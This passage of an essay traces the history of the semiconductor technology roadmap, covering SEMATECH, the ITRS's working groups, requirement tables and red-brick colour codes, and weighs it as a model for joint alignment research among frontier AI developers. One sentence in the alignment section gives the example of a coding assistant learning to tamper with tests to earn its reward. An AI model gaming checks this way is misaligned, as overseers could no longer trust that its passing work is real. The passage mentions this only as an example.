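# The semiconductor industry's technology roadmap as a model for alignment research

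## What the semiconductor roadmap was and why it is proposed as a model

A technology roadmap is a published plan that sets dated targets for a technology and lists the research needed to reach them. From the early 1990s to 2016, competing chipmakers jointly wrote one with their suppliers and researchers from universities and government laboratories. Its international version, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), was public and set out the industry's research needs up to 15 years ahead. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are also rivals with technical problems in common, above all making those systems safe. The chip roadmap is a candidate model for how they might plan that work together.

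### Chip generations and Moore's law

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring between them. Manufacturers improve chips mainly by shrinking these parts, and they do it in steps. Each step is a technology node: a generation of manufacturing, with its own machines, materials and processes, which takes its name from a length. In the 1990s that length was roughly the size of the smallest feature on the chip, so the 250-nanometre node followed the 350-nanometre node. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

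Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip grows exponentially. It goes back to a 1965 article by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) puts the rate at a doubling every 18 months. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives the same rate as a factor of four every three years. William Spencer, who ran the American chipmakers' research consortium SEMATECH, wrote this insiders' history with Thomas Seidel around 1995.

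Physics does not guarantee that the growth happens on schedule. The industry's 1992 roadmap shows how many advances a single generation required. Between 1992 and 1995, the smallest feature was to shrink from 500 to 350 nanometres, a factor of 0.7 in each direction, so that each component would take up about half the area and twice as many would fit in the same space. Memory chips were also to grow from 132 to 200 square millimetres. Together, these changes would let a chip hold about three times as many bits. The roadmap called for four times as many, 64 megabits instead of 16, so designers had to make up the difference.

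A chipmaker cannot do all this alone. Lithography, for example, uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the silicon. A new lithography machine is of little use if the masks that carry the pattern, the light-sensitive coating or the measuring instruments arrive two years later, and all of these may come from different suppliers. Each supplier has to decide years ahead what to develop, and needs to know what the others will have ready and when. A roadmap gives them a common set of dates. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997), a report for Sandia National Laboratories that used the chip industry as its worked case, defined a roadmap as the result of a planning process that identifies an industry's common performance targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for meeting them, and a common path for research and development. The chip roadmap set out its targets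 in tables, with a value for each technical parameter in each year.

### From Japan's consortia to the last edition

The American roadmap began as a response to Japan. In the late 1970s, Japan launched joint government and industry projects on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means packing very many transistors onto one chip. The economist Kenneth Flamm writes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) that most observers thought the projects had greatly improved Japanese manufacturing. Flamm was partly judging his own work, since as an official he had helped devise the later policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. American suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales fell from 69 percent in 1983 to 51 percent in 1988, while Japan's rose from 25 to 40 percent, according to the law scholar Kevin Frazier in The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*.

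In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, described the decline of American chipmaking as a matter of national security. The government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, an industry consortium with a budget of $200 million a year. Fourteen companies joined, each pledging 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. SEMATECH received $870 million in public subsidies, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), before its directors voted in 1996 to stop taking federal money.

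Before the consortium had a building, about 20 planners from its future member companies organised workshops. At the first, in Monterey, California, participants picked topics for about 30 more. The lithography group saw at once that dates mattered, because new machines took so long to develop that the industry had to choose soon if it wanted them by 1993.

These first plans served one consortium. Planning expanded to the whole country through the National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors, which Congress had set up in 1988. Nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government attended its Micro Tech 2000 workshop to consider whether American industry could have a 120-nanometre process ready by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. Spencer and Seidel recall that the industry generally felt afterwards that it could, but whether doing so would be profitable was less certain.

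The committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, to take over the work, and Gordon Moore led the effort. About 200 people met in Irving, Texas, in 1992. They stopped planning around a single target chip and listed what the industry would need for each of the next five generations. Two years later, nearly 300 people met to revise the roadmap. They assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the group kept the old rate because it could not agree on how fast progress would slow down.

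At first, these efforts were open only to American companies. SEMATECH turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, although NEC had a plant in the United States. But by the mid-1990s much of the best equipment came from abroad, SEMATECH had begun joint projects with foreign chipmakers, and a national roadmap covered less and less of the industry. In April 1998 the Semiconductor Industry Association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to help write the next roadmap.

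| Plan | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH planning workshops | June 1987 to March 1988 | One consortium, with goals up to 1993 |
| Micro Tech 2000 | Workshop April 1991, report August 1991 | One target chip for 2000 |
| First industry roadmap | Workshop November 1992, publication 1993 | Five generations, up to 2007 |
| National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) | 1994 | First edition under that title, up to 2010 |
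| Last NTRS | 1997 | Last national edition |
| ITRS 1998 Update | 1998 | Five regions revise the 1997 tables |
| First full ITRS | 1999 | Five regions write a complete edition |
| Last ITRS | Dated 2015, released 2016 | Wider focus on whole systems and applications |

Other accounts often differ from these dates by a year or so, usually because they count a different event. The Association's 2001 foreword dates the first NTRS to 1992, the year of the Irving workshop, but the documents came out in 1993 under another name. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022) counts the 1998 Update as the first ITRS. It also gives 1997 as the year the committee became international, which is hard to reconcile with an invitation sent in April 1998. Flamm dates both the Micro Tech 2000 workshop and its report to 1992. Spencer and Seidel are more reliable here, since one of them worked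 with Moore on the follow-up and they cite the report itself, dated 1991.

The ITRS is said to have ended in either 2015 or 2016 because its last edition was dated 2015 but appeared in 2016. By then the industry expected ordinary transistors to reach the limit of their shrinking within the period the roadmap covered. According to *What is the IRDS?*, a broader successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, started in May 2016 under IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The successor did not satisfy everyone. *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (2025) describes the loss of the ITRS as a "void" followed by years of disjointed effort, although that paper was presenting a replacement and had reason to make the gap look large.

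### Alignment research and the frontier developers

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern AI models on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and a model can learn to earn the reward in a way the developers did not want. For example, a programming assistant trained to make software pass its tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

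Safety research includes alignment as well as testing for dangerous abilities, monitoring, and protection against misuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. A roadmap might start from a list like this, but one like the chipmakers' would also attach dates and numbers to the items.

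Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. A recent list of the American ones comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the President signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which chiefly designs AI chips. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, so these rivals now have a regular occasion to talk, roughly as the chipmakers did in 1987. They lack a jointly funded body like SEMATECH. Some money for alignment is pooled outside the companies. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has joined a public-private coalition that plans to direct up to $20 million to alignment research. That is only one of several funds, but it amounts to a tenth of what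 SEMATECH could spend in a year.

### Earlier proposals

The people who made the chip roadmap thought the method would work elsewhere. Spencer and Seidel called the roadmap's coordination a model for other industries. They also wanted more roadmaps for science, to reduce duplicated research that gave nobody a competitive edge, and mentioned physics, biology, chemistry and, "probably", computer science.

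An early attempt at roadmapping in AI had no visible link to the chip industry. In 2016, Rosa and Feyereisl proposed an AI Roadmap Institute in *Consolidating the Search for General AI*. Both worked at GoodAI, a Prague company that Marek Rosa had founded with $10 million of his own money. Research groups were publishing their own plans for reaching general AI, each in its own vocabulary. The institute would collect these plans, translate them into common terms and show where they agreed, where they differed and which steps still needed research. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page lists two categories of roadmap, one for reaching general AI and one for keeping humanity safe.

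The institute seems to have faded within a year or so. The latest event GoodAI lists for it is a May 2017 workshop on how to keep AI research from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety. GoodAI now lists founding the institute among its past activities, and has moved on to AI agents with long-term memory, a computer game and drone swarms. Even at its most active, the institute would have differed from the ITRS. The chip companies wrote a plan for their own use, and their engineers took part in the work. GoodAI, with a research team of about 20, was offering to compare plans written by other people, who had no particular reason to change them in response.

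In The Fulcrum, Frazier calls for a "SEMATECH for AI" that would pay for pre-competitive research, such as tests of what models can do. Rivals can do this research together or share it because none of them expects to win customers by keeping it private. But Frazier proposes copying the consortium rather than the roadmap, and the purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* also describes SEMATECH as a past case of coordination in the chip industry. No author appears to have argued that the ITRS itself should be the model for alignment research.

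### The argument in four premises

The argument that follows is therefore a reconstruction. It joins what chip historians say about the roadmap to what AI researchers say about cooperation.

1. The chip roadmap made rivals' research add up to more than it otherwise would have.
2. It could do so because the rivals had research they could share, targets they could measure, legal permission to cooperate, and reasons to follow the plan.
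3. Alignment research has these conditions or could be given them.
4. So a shared roadmap could coordinate alignment research across frontier developers.

The first premise is a claim about cause and effect, and most of the testimony for it comes from people who were involved. Flamm reports a common belief in the industry that close coordination had sped up innovation, but also says that global competition was intensifying at the same time, which would have pushed companies in the same direction. People can also easily credit the roadmap with SEMATECH's achievements. Intel said that the $17 million it had paid into the consortium saved it $300 million in production. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence for the roadmap's effect because SEMATECH did a good deal besides planning.

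There is evidence for the second premise on each of the four conditions. Contributors to the 2001 edition agreed that much of the industry's research had to be in a shared "pre-competitive domain", because no single company could easily pay for all of it. The roadmap's targets were lengths, costs and dates. A 1980s American law gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust suits. A company that fell behind the schedule risked its rivals reaching the market first with better chips.

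The argument holds only if the list of four conditions is complete, and the evidence cannot show that it is. The chipmakers also had nearly three decades of steady improvement to extrapolate from, and suppliers who sold the same machines to all of them. If the roadmap depended on those things too, a roadmap for alignment research could fail even if the field met all four conditions.

Writers on AI have paid the most attention to the third premise, though they discuss its parts separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that some safety advances give a developer very little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggested joint research on verifying what AI systems can do, shared datasets for safety work, and agreement on common benchmarks,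 which also bear on measurement. It added that active collaboration of this kind was still fairly limited. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from working together even when the benefits are clear.

Spencer and Seidel admit that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written, and that scientists who do basic research believe their work is too unpredictable to put on one. The chip industry could largely accept this because most of what it planned was engineering along a known path. The objection is much harder to set aside for alignment, because researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like.

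## How the roadmap was made and what it contained

Chipmakers also had to plan around problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. They set a target number and a year for each one, as they did for everything else in the roadmap, and coloured the target red. Hundreds of engineers from competing companies first had to agree on the numbers.

### Who wrote it

An International Roadmap Committee, with two to four members from each of the five sponsoring regions, guided the work, hosted the meetings and edited the result. International working groups wrote the chapters. Most groups covered one stage of making a chip, such as design, lithography, wiring or packaging. The others dealt with matters that affect every stage, such as metrology, the science of measurement. There were 12 groups in 2001 and 16 by 2007.

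Each region also had its own working groups, which sent one or two people to the corresponding international group. According to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2003), Korea had 32 experts in its groups that year and the United States had 395, so the delegate system kept the Americans from outnumbering everyone else at the international meetings. Japan's electronics industry association ran a national roadmap committee. In 2012 the committee, chaired by Hidemi Ishiuchi of Toshiba, translated the ITRS's *Metrology* (2011) into Japanese.

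In all, 936 experts volunteered for the 2003 edition, about a hundred more than in 2001. Of these, 549 worked for chipmakers, 181 for suppliers of equipment and materials, and 183 for universities, research institutes and consortia. The mix depended on how close a subject was to use in manufacturing. Suppliers made up 58 percent of the group on wiring, which needed new machines and materials soon, but only 8 percent of the group on experimental devices, where 42 percent were researchers.

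Group chairs could come from government or universities as well as from chipmakers. George Orji, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), led the metrology group for the 2013 edition with Alain Diebold of the State University of New York. In NIST's *PML Leadership Prominent Throughout Newly Released ITRS* (2014), Orji describes the job as coordinating the writing and seeking information from colleagues and across the industry. Michael Gaitan, who chaired another group, had to merge sections by several authors with different writing styles into one chapter.

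### How drafts became an edition

The method goes back to the American workshops. Before the 1992 meeting in Irving, each working group wrote a rough draft, or "strawman", revised it with its members, and circulated the new version with the main issues marked. During the three-day workshop, the groups alternated between their own sessions and joint ones, because a decision about lithography could disrupt the plans for wiring or materials. They continued until they agreed or until the closing session, where anyone could argue about the unresolved issues. By 1994 the groups settled so much in advance that the workshop needed only one day. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the process at about $1 million a year, which presumably leaves out the volunteers' salaries.

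The ITRS followed this procedure over a longer cycle. Regional groups reviewed the drafts every quarter, and the international groups met three times for the 2003 edition, in Amsterdam, San Francisco and Hsinchu. The rest of the industry could comment at public conferences. The committee published a complete edition in odd years and corrected the tables in even ones. In 2002 the groups revised more than 100 tables. Hacker and Diebold's *2012 Updates to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) Metrology Chapter* describes a group that spent 2012 revising its tables and starting the text for 2013. With the 15-year horizon, the 2001 edition ran to 2016 and the 2003 edition to 2018.

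Experts who set requirements by agreement tend to choose cautious numbers, since they may later have to meet them. To counter this, the committee first drew up top-level tables of a chip's main dimensions for each year, based partly on the business aim of keeping up the historical rate of improvement. The working groups then modeled their own tables on these. The 2003 ITRS calls this a "top-down business incentive" to balance the groups' tendency to become conservative.

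The groups also tied individual rows of their tables to rows in the top-level tables. If the committee moved a top-level row forward by a year, the dependent rows moved with it by default. This gave every group a first version of its new table and applied schedule changes to all the chapters at once.

The covers of the ITRS carried a notice that it was intended "for technology assessment only", without regard to commercial considerations about individual products or equipment. The notice still appeared on the ITRS's *Metrology* (2015), in the last edition. The roadmap did cover economics, though the notice ruled out judgments on a particular company's machine. In 1992 the planners had already budgeted the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon and allotted 35 percent of it to lithography. Later editions had their own cost tables.

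### One requirement and the tasks that follow from it

The gate is the part of a transistor that turns the current on and off. Shorter gates make faster transistors, but the gates on a chip also have to be nearly equal in length, because variation between them limits how fast a microprocessor can run. Levinson (2003), who contributed to the lithography chapter, ranked controlling such dimensions among the biggest challenges for lithography, particularly in microprocessors.

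The ITRS's *Lithography* (2003) has a row for the variation in gate length that printing may cause. The table below lists this variation with the gate length and three requirements that suppliers had to meet. The last row comes from the ITRS's *Metrology* (2003). All values are in nanometres.

| Requirement | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished gate length | 45 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
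| Variation in gate length from printing | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Variation in line width on an ordinary mask | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Roughness of a line in the resist | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Precision of the measuring instrument | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Factories make a gate in two steps. A lithography machine prints its outline in the light-sensitive coating, or resist, and an etching process then cuts the gate out of the layer underneath. Both steps introduce errors. The lithography group allowed a total variation of 10 percent of the finished gate length, measured as three standard deviations, a range that covers about 99.7 percent of gates if the errors follow a bell curve. It assumed that printing would cause 80 percent of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and etching the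 other 20 percent. For a gate of length L, the limit for printing is therefore:

0.10 × L × √0.8 ≈ 0.089 × L

The formula gives 4.0 nanometres for the 45-nanometre gate of 2003 and 1.8 nanometres for the 20-nanometre gate of 2009. It reproduces every value in the row, so a company that builds lithography machines could see how its target was calculated.

A mask maker had to take the calculation a step further. A mask's pattern is four times its final size, so its lines can be off by four times as much as the lines on the chip. However, the group allotted only 40 percent of the printing variation to the mask, and printing exaggerates a mask's errors. For ordinary masks, the roadmap put the exaggeration factor at 1.4 until 2006 and 1.6 from 2007. The limit for 2003 was thus 4.0 × 0.4 × 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 4.6 nanometres, and the same calculation gives 1.8 for 2009. The alternating phase-shift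 mask, a more elaborate design, has a factor of 1, which raises the 2009 limit to 2.9 nanometres. The chapter printed a row for each kind, and a mask maker could try to make ordinary masks more accurately or switch to the kind that needed less accuracy.

The resist supplier had to make smoother lines, with a roughness below 8 percent of the gate length. The lithography group noted that the permitted variation was becoming comparable to the size of a polymer unit in the resist, which suggests that refining the old materials might not be enough.

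The error of a measuring instrument had to be no more than a fifth of the variation it was checking, and that error included any disagreement between instruments. The metrology group thought this very hard to achieve. In the near term, a factory could get round the problem by measuring all its gates on a single instrument. For lines of 25 nanometres, the group expected to need a breakthrough because the known methods might not work at that size.

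The year at the top of a column was the year of production, when a first company started making chips with the technology and a second followed within about three months. Lithography machines, resists and masks for manufacturing had to be available one year before production, and the capability to develop the process two or three years before production. For the 2007 column, the finished products were therefore due in 2006 and the development capability in 2004 or 2005, so a supplier reading the 2003 edition had only one or two years to get ready for development.

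Each supplier could work on its share of the permitted error without knowing how the others would meet theirs, because engineers knew how the errors combine. The shares were negotiable, since physics does not dictate that a mask gets 40 percent. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, noted that lithography had received a larger share of the permitted gate variation and that gate control still accounted for the first red entries in its table. A roadmap for alignment would need a comparable way to split one target into separate tasks.

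Contributors to the roadmap also disputed its numbers. Allgair (2003), another contributor to the metrology chapter, examined the limits on overlay, which is how closely each printed layer lines up with the one below. Allgair calculated that misalignment would spoil more than 3 percent of first-pass output at the 65-nanometre node, and concluded that the roadmap's limits needed to be tightened substantially. Critics could dispute specific numbers in a table like this, which is probably one reason the numbers improved with use.

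### The colour code and the red brick wall

Every cell in a requirements table was marked to show how ready the industry was to meet that requirement. The original markings were white, yellow and red, and the 2003 edition added one for interim solutions.

| Marking | State of the technology | Consequence for production |
|---|---|---|
| White | Solutions exist and companies are optimising them | Current tools meet the target at a workable cost |
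| Yellow | Engineers know a solution but have to develop it further | Experts are confident it will be ready in time |
| Interim | The available solutions have limitations | Production starts on time with work-arounds |
| Red | Nobody knows a solution fit for manufacturing | Progress might end here without a breakthrough |

The row for gate variation has the interim marking in the 2003 column, so factories were already starting production with work-arounds in the year the edition came out.

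Engineers used the term "red brick wall" for the place where the red cells began. Kahng (2002), who worked on the design chapter, defined a red brick as a requirement with no known solution, or as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. Semiconductor Digest observed that in the 1999 edition, the tables for the years after 2005 had so much red that they looked like a wall.

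The predicted date of the wall changed from one edition to the next. The 1999 edition put it at 2005. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) warned that the industry could reach it as early as 2003, because companies were shrinking their chips faster than planned. In 2003 the contributors reported that research had pushed some of the difficulties further into the future. One new candidate solution was immersion lithography, which puts a liquid between the lens and the silicon so that the machine can print finer lines. The 2003 edition also gave the date in the earlier warning as 2005 or 2006, which does not match the 2001 edition. Perhaps the two sets of editors were looking at different tables, since not every row turned red in the same year.

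Red covered two different situations. In some cases the experts agreed that the industry would reach the value eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any of the proposed methods. In others they agreed that the industry would never reach it, either because a work-around would make the number irrelevant or because progress would end. The editors explained the distinction in the text but used the same colour for both situations, although the difference would have mattered to anyone deciding where to spend research money.

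The roadmap's editors insisted that a red number was a warning and not a target. Some readers assumed that every number in the roadmap was certain to be achieved, whatever its colour, and the editors called this "a serious mistake".

### Forecast, need or commitment

The entry of 1.8 nanometres for 2009 could be a forecast, a statement of need, or a commitment. If it is a forecast, it is wrong unless lithographers can control gates that well by 2009. If it is a statement of need, it means that lithographers must reach that level for chips to keep improving at the old rate, which can be true even if everyone fails. If it is a commitment, somebody has promised to deliver it and others can hold them to the promise.

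The contributors mainly meant to state the industry's research and development needs. They assumed that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by roughly 25 percent a year, as it had in the past, and asked which technical capabilities this would require. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) describes the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a way to indicate where research should focus. Earlier editions call it the industry's best current estimate of those needs.

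But their wording was inconsistent. The foreword of the 2003 edition opens by describing the document as a prediction of the main trends over 15 years, and a later passage describes its focus as forecasting when the most advanced technologies would first appear. In 2007 the editors conceded that the roadmap was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies had benchmarked each other against it. They thought a target could reasonably guide forecasts if engineers already had a solution or an acceptable work-around for it. The numbers in white and yellow cells were therefore close to forecasts, while those in red cells were needs that the industry might never meet.

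The 2007 ITRS is much clearer about commitments. It states that taking part "does not imply in any way a commitment" to comply with the targets, and that nobody should use them as a basis for legal claims in commercial disputes. This must have made it easier for companies to agree to difficult targets. But the roadmap had no means of enforcing them, so any pressure to keep up had to come from competitors and customers who had read the same tables.

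### What companies still had to decide

The roadmap named candidate solutions, but its contributors tried not to choose between them. In the 2003 edition, they gave a few as examples, stressed that the lists were incomplete, and said that listing a method did not mean endorsing it. They said they hoped the roadmap would inspire other solutions.

The candidates could be very different. For printing the 45-nanometre generation, the lithography chapter listed light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres, 193-nanometre light through a liquid, extreme ultraviolet light, and electron beams. Some of these would have required largely new machines, masks and resists. The editors initially left extreme ultraviolet off the list for that generation and had to post a correction. For measuring the same generation of chips, the metrology chapter listed five known techniques and an "innovative method", a placeholder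 for a technique nobody had come up with yet.

Chipmakers were free to use different materials at the same node, or to adopt a new generation after the leaders did. The dates in the roadmap's tables applied only to the first companies to reach production, and many others chose to wait.

This freedom was expensive for suppliers because they could not be sure which option would win. The lithography group counted finding the resources to develop several technologies at once among its most difficult challenges. Many makers of measuring instruments were small companies that sold their first machines to people developing new processes and got large orders from chipmakers only several years later. The metrology group wrote in 2003 that the industry's existing arrangements could not support such a delayed return on investment. Its members could specify the instrument that the industry would need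 in 2009, but the roadmap had no budget to build it.

### How research funders used it

Organisations with money used the roadmap to decide where to spend it. Spencer and Seidel report that the roadmap became SEMATECH's strategic plan and that the consortium organised its programmes under the same technical headings. The 1992 exercise had shown that investment was out of balance between manufacturing technology and fields such as design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's directors responded by starting work in the neglected areas in 1993. The US government also used the roadmap to help set its semiconductor research priorities. Spencer headed SEMATECH, so he knew how it used the roadmap, but he also had an interest in showing that the roadmap mattered.

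Two decades later, staff at a public laboratory gave similar testimony. Orji told NIST that knowing the industry's requirements helped its researchers decide where to focus. Laurie Locascio, who directed NIST's materials laboratory, valued the roadmap for strategic planning because it represented the consensus of a major industry.

Chipmakers fund university research through a consortium called the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC). SRC and SEMATECH organised the 1992 workshop, and SRC's representative, Burger, led the steering committee. Two years later Burger was one of three people responsible for the top-level characteristics that framed all the other tables. SRC therefore helped draw up the list of unsolved problems. The red cells were a natural source of research topics for it, since they needed breakthroughs and no company had a proven solution to protect. Spencer and Seidel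 do not describe how SRC turned the list into grants, so its use of the roadmap is harder to establish than SEMATECH's.

Not all academics welcomed this kind of guidance. According to Spencer and Seidel, most universities believed that individual professors and their graduate students were best suited to choose their own research directions. Later editions of the roadmap partly accommodated that view in how they treated experimental devices. The contributors wrote in 2003 that they wanted to "cast a broad net" and accepted that some ideas would prove impractical. They described how each device worked, how mature it was and what obstacles it faced, and gave only a few speculative estimates of how well it might eventually perform.

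## Whether the roadmap changed the pace of research

Even fairly reliable suppliers can hold up a new generation of chips if there are enough of them. Suppose the new chips need new products from ten suppliers, each with a 90 percent chance of being ready by a certain date. If their delays are independent, the chance that all ten will be ready is only about 35 percent. When one is late, the other nine have spent their research money too early and have to wait for orders.

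Besides giving suppliers a common date, a roadmap can show which part is furthest behind, so that the industry can put more money into it. Such a part is a showstopper, because it will hold up the whole schedule if its problems aren't solved. According to Flamm, one aim of the roadmap process is to increase research on likely showstoppers.

But the industry already had a rough timetable. From the mid-1970s, memory makers quadrupled the capacity of their chips about every three years, and other companies planned around Moore's law. According to Flamm, companies kept to this pace because they expected their competitors to, not necessarily because it was the most profitable. So the roadmap should get credit only for what it added to an informal timetable that was already working fairly well.

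### From three years to two

Spencer took over SEMATECH in 1992 and set out to cut the time between nodes from three years to two. If each node doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area, that number grows 16-fold over twelve years at the old pace (four doublings) and 64-fold at the new one (six doublings).

Real nodes did not always double transistor density. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) uses figures that Intel gave its shareholders to calculate that the area per transistor fell by 38 percent at each node between 130 and 22 nanometres, instead of the 50 percent needed for a doubling, mainly because the wiring became more complex. Flamm suspects that Intel reported a trend rather than its actual averages, because the figure is the same for every node. At a 38 percent reduction per node, six nodes increase density about 18 times, slightly more than four doublings would.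 A faster series of nodes can therefore bring much less extra progress than the number of nodes suggests.

The main evidence that SEMATECH reached its goal is the 250-nanometre node, which came into use a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had predicted. The 1997 edition then called for two-year intervals from that point on. Spencer and Seidel reproduce the schedules from the three earlier plans:

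| Smallest feature (nanometres) | Micro Tech 2000, 1991 | First industry roadmap, 1992 | NTRS, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 180 | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 120 or 130 | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 |

The Micro Tech 2000 planners had outlined a faster schedule, but the next two roadmaps returned to the historical pace. The roadmap adopted the two-year cycle only in 1997, the year the 250-nanometre node arrived, so its published dates can hardly have led anyone to prepare early. If the roadmap sped up progress in those years, it must have been through the meetings and the joint work on showstoppers, or by giving companies a date to beat.

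Flamm's later study also makes the early arrival look less impressive. It compares Intel with the memory makers, who at the time were usually the first to use a new node. Intel reached 350 nanometres in 1995, a year after them, and had caught up by 1997, at 250 nanometres. That would put the memory makers at 350 nanometres in 1994 and 250 in 1997, still three years apart. If all these sources give dates for the same event, the 1994 roadmap predicted both nodes a year too late but was right about the interval between them, and only Intel had moved to a two-year interval.

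The industry's roadmaps first dated the start of the two-year cycle to 1995, but editions after 2004 moved the date to 1998. Flamm prefers the mid-1990s and cites work by the economists Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel. The date matters because chip prices began to fall faster after 1995. If the interval between nodes did not shrink until 1998, something else must have started the faster decline.

### What the faster cycle was worth

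Economists use quality-adjusted prices to measure progress in chips. These prices track what a buyer pays for the same capability as the products improve. Flamm's 2009 chapter compares the yearly change in these prices before and after 1995.

| Product | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| Memory chips | −8% | −48% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Optoelectronics | +3% | −10% |
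| Diodes and other single components | +4% | −9% |

Microprocessor computing power that cost $100 would cost about $13 after four years at the earlier rate and about $2 at the later rate.

Flamm estimates that roughly half of the fall in microprocessor prices came from cheaper transistor manufacturing and the rest from other factors, including better chip design and possibly thinner profit margins. The change from a new node every three years to one every two years accounts for perhaps one-sixth to one-third of the manufacturing half, or between a twelfth and a sixth of the total fall. Flamm calls the faster cycle's role significant but not predominant, and adds that the estimate is too low because it leaves out the greater speed of smaller transistors.

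A simple calculation can check the upper figure of one-third. If processing a given area of silicon costs about the same at every node, the cost of a transistor halves with each node, falling 21 percent a year with three-year nodes and 29 percent with two-year nodes. After a year on the faster cycle, a transistor costs 11 percent less than it would have on the slower one. The actual change in microprocessor prices was much larger. After a year at the late-1990s rate of decline, a given amount of computing power cost 36 percent less than it would have at the earlier rate. Most of the acceleration must have come from something other than the shorter interval, unless the extra speed of small transistors was worth a great deal.

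Processor speed mattered, but its growth did not follow the node schedule. In Flamm's later study, the performance of Intel's desktop processors on a standard set of programs grew by about 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, but by only 33 percent a year from late 2000 to 2004, even though new nodes arrived every two years throughout both periods.

The last rows of the table also weaken the case that the roadmap sped up progress. A diode is a simple component, and its maker gains little from being able to print a 250-nanometre line. Yet diode prices went from rising 4 percent a year to falling 9 percent a year. Whatever caused that change probably affected microprocessors and memory as well, so part of their acceleration may have had nothing to do with the roadmap.

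Flamm helped open SEMATECH to foreign companies and later consulted for it, and so had some stake in a favourable answer. That makes the modest size of the estimate more believable. Flamm hedges the causal claim in both studies, writing in 2009 that the roadmap "appears to have succeeded" in changing the pace, and in 2021 that it "apparently" did.

### Competition, demand and Intel

Chipmakers faced stronger competition in these years, and demand was unusually high. Spencer and Seidel report that worldwide sales grew by more than 25 percent in both 1993 and 1994, compared with a long-run average of a little over 15 percent. Companies with that much new revenue can afford to replace their factories more often.

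Intel had a reason to speed up that did not depend on the roadmap. It left the memory business in 1985 and concentrated its research on chip design, and by the late 1980s its manufacturing was well behind the leaders. In 1991 it was three years behind the memory makers at the 800-nanometre node. According to Flamm, Intel began adopting nodes every two years to catch up, while the rest of the industry kept to a three-year cycle.

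The historian Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Gordon Moore and close associates at Intel established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation, because Intel depended on other companies for its materials and equipment. On this account, the roadmap did change the pace, but mainly by passing one large customer's goals on to its suppliers. Lécuyer also credits Intel's skilful management of the roadmaps with helping it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. A plan among companies of more equal strength might not have had the same influence.

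The roadmap may also have sped up research by making companies compete harder. If a chipmaker reads that the industry expects a node in 1998, it learns when its rivals will probably be ready and that it could beat them by being ready in 1997. This effect would be nearly the opposite of the cooperation that people usually praise the roadmap for.

These explanations are hard to separate because there is no comparison group. The sponsors distributed the 1992 and 1994 roadmaps free around the world, so every major chipmaker could use them. SEMATECH is easier to study, since some American chipmakers joined and others did not.

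### Research spending at SEMATECH's members

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked how membership in the consortium changed what companies spent on research and development. They reasoned that spending would rise if companies used the consortium to commit themselves to research that benefits everyone, which each would otherwise leave to the others. If companies instead used it to share work that each had been doing separately, spending would fall without any loss of knowledge.

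Their data covered 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members. Members spent 10.5 percent of their sales on research before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards. Non-members went from 7.4 to 11.3 percent, but this might only mean that newer companies did more research than the ones they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore estimated an equation of this form:

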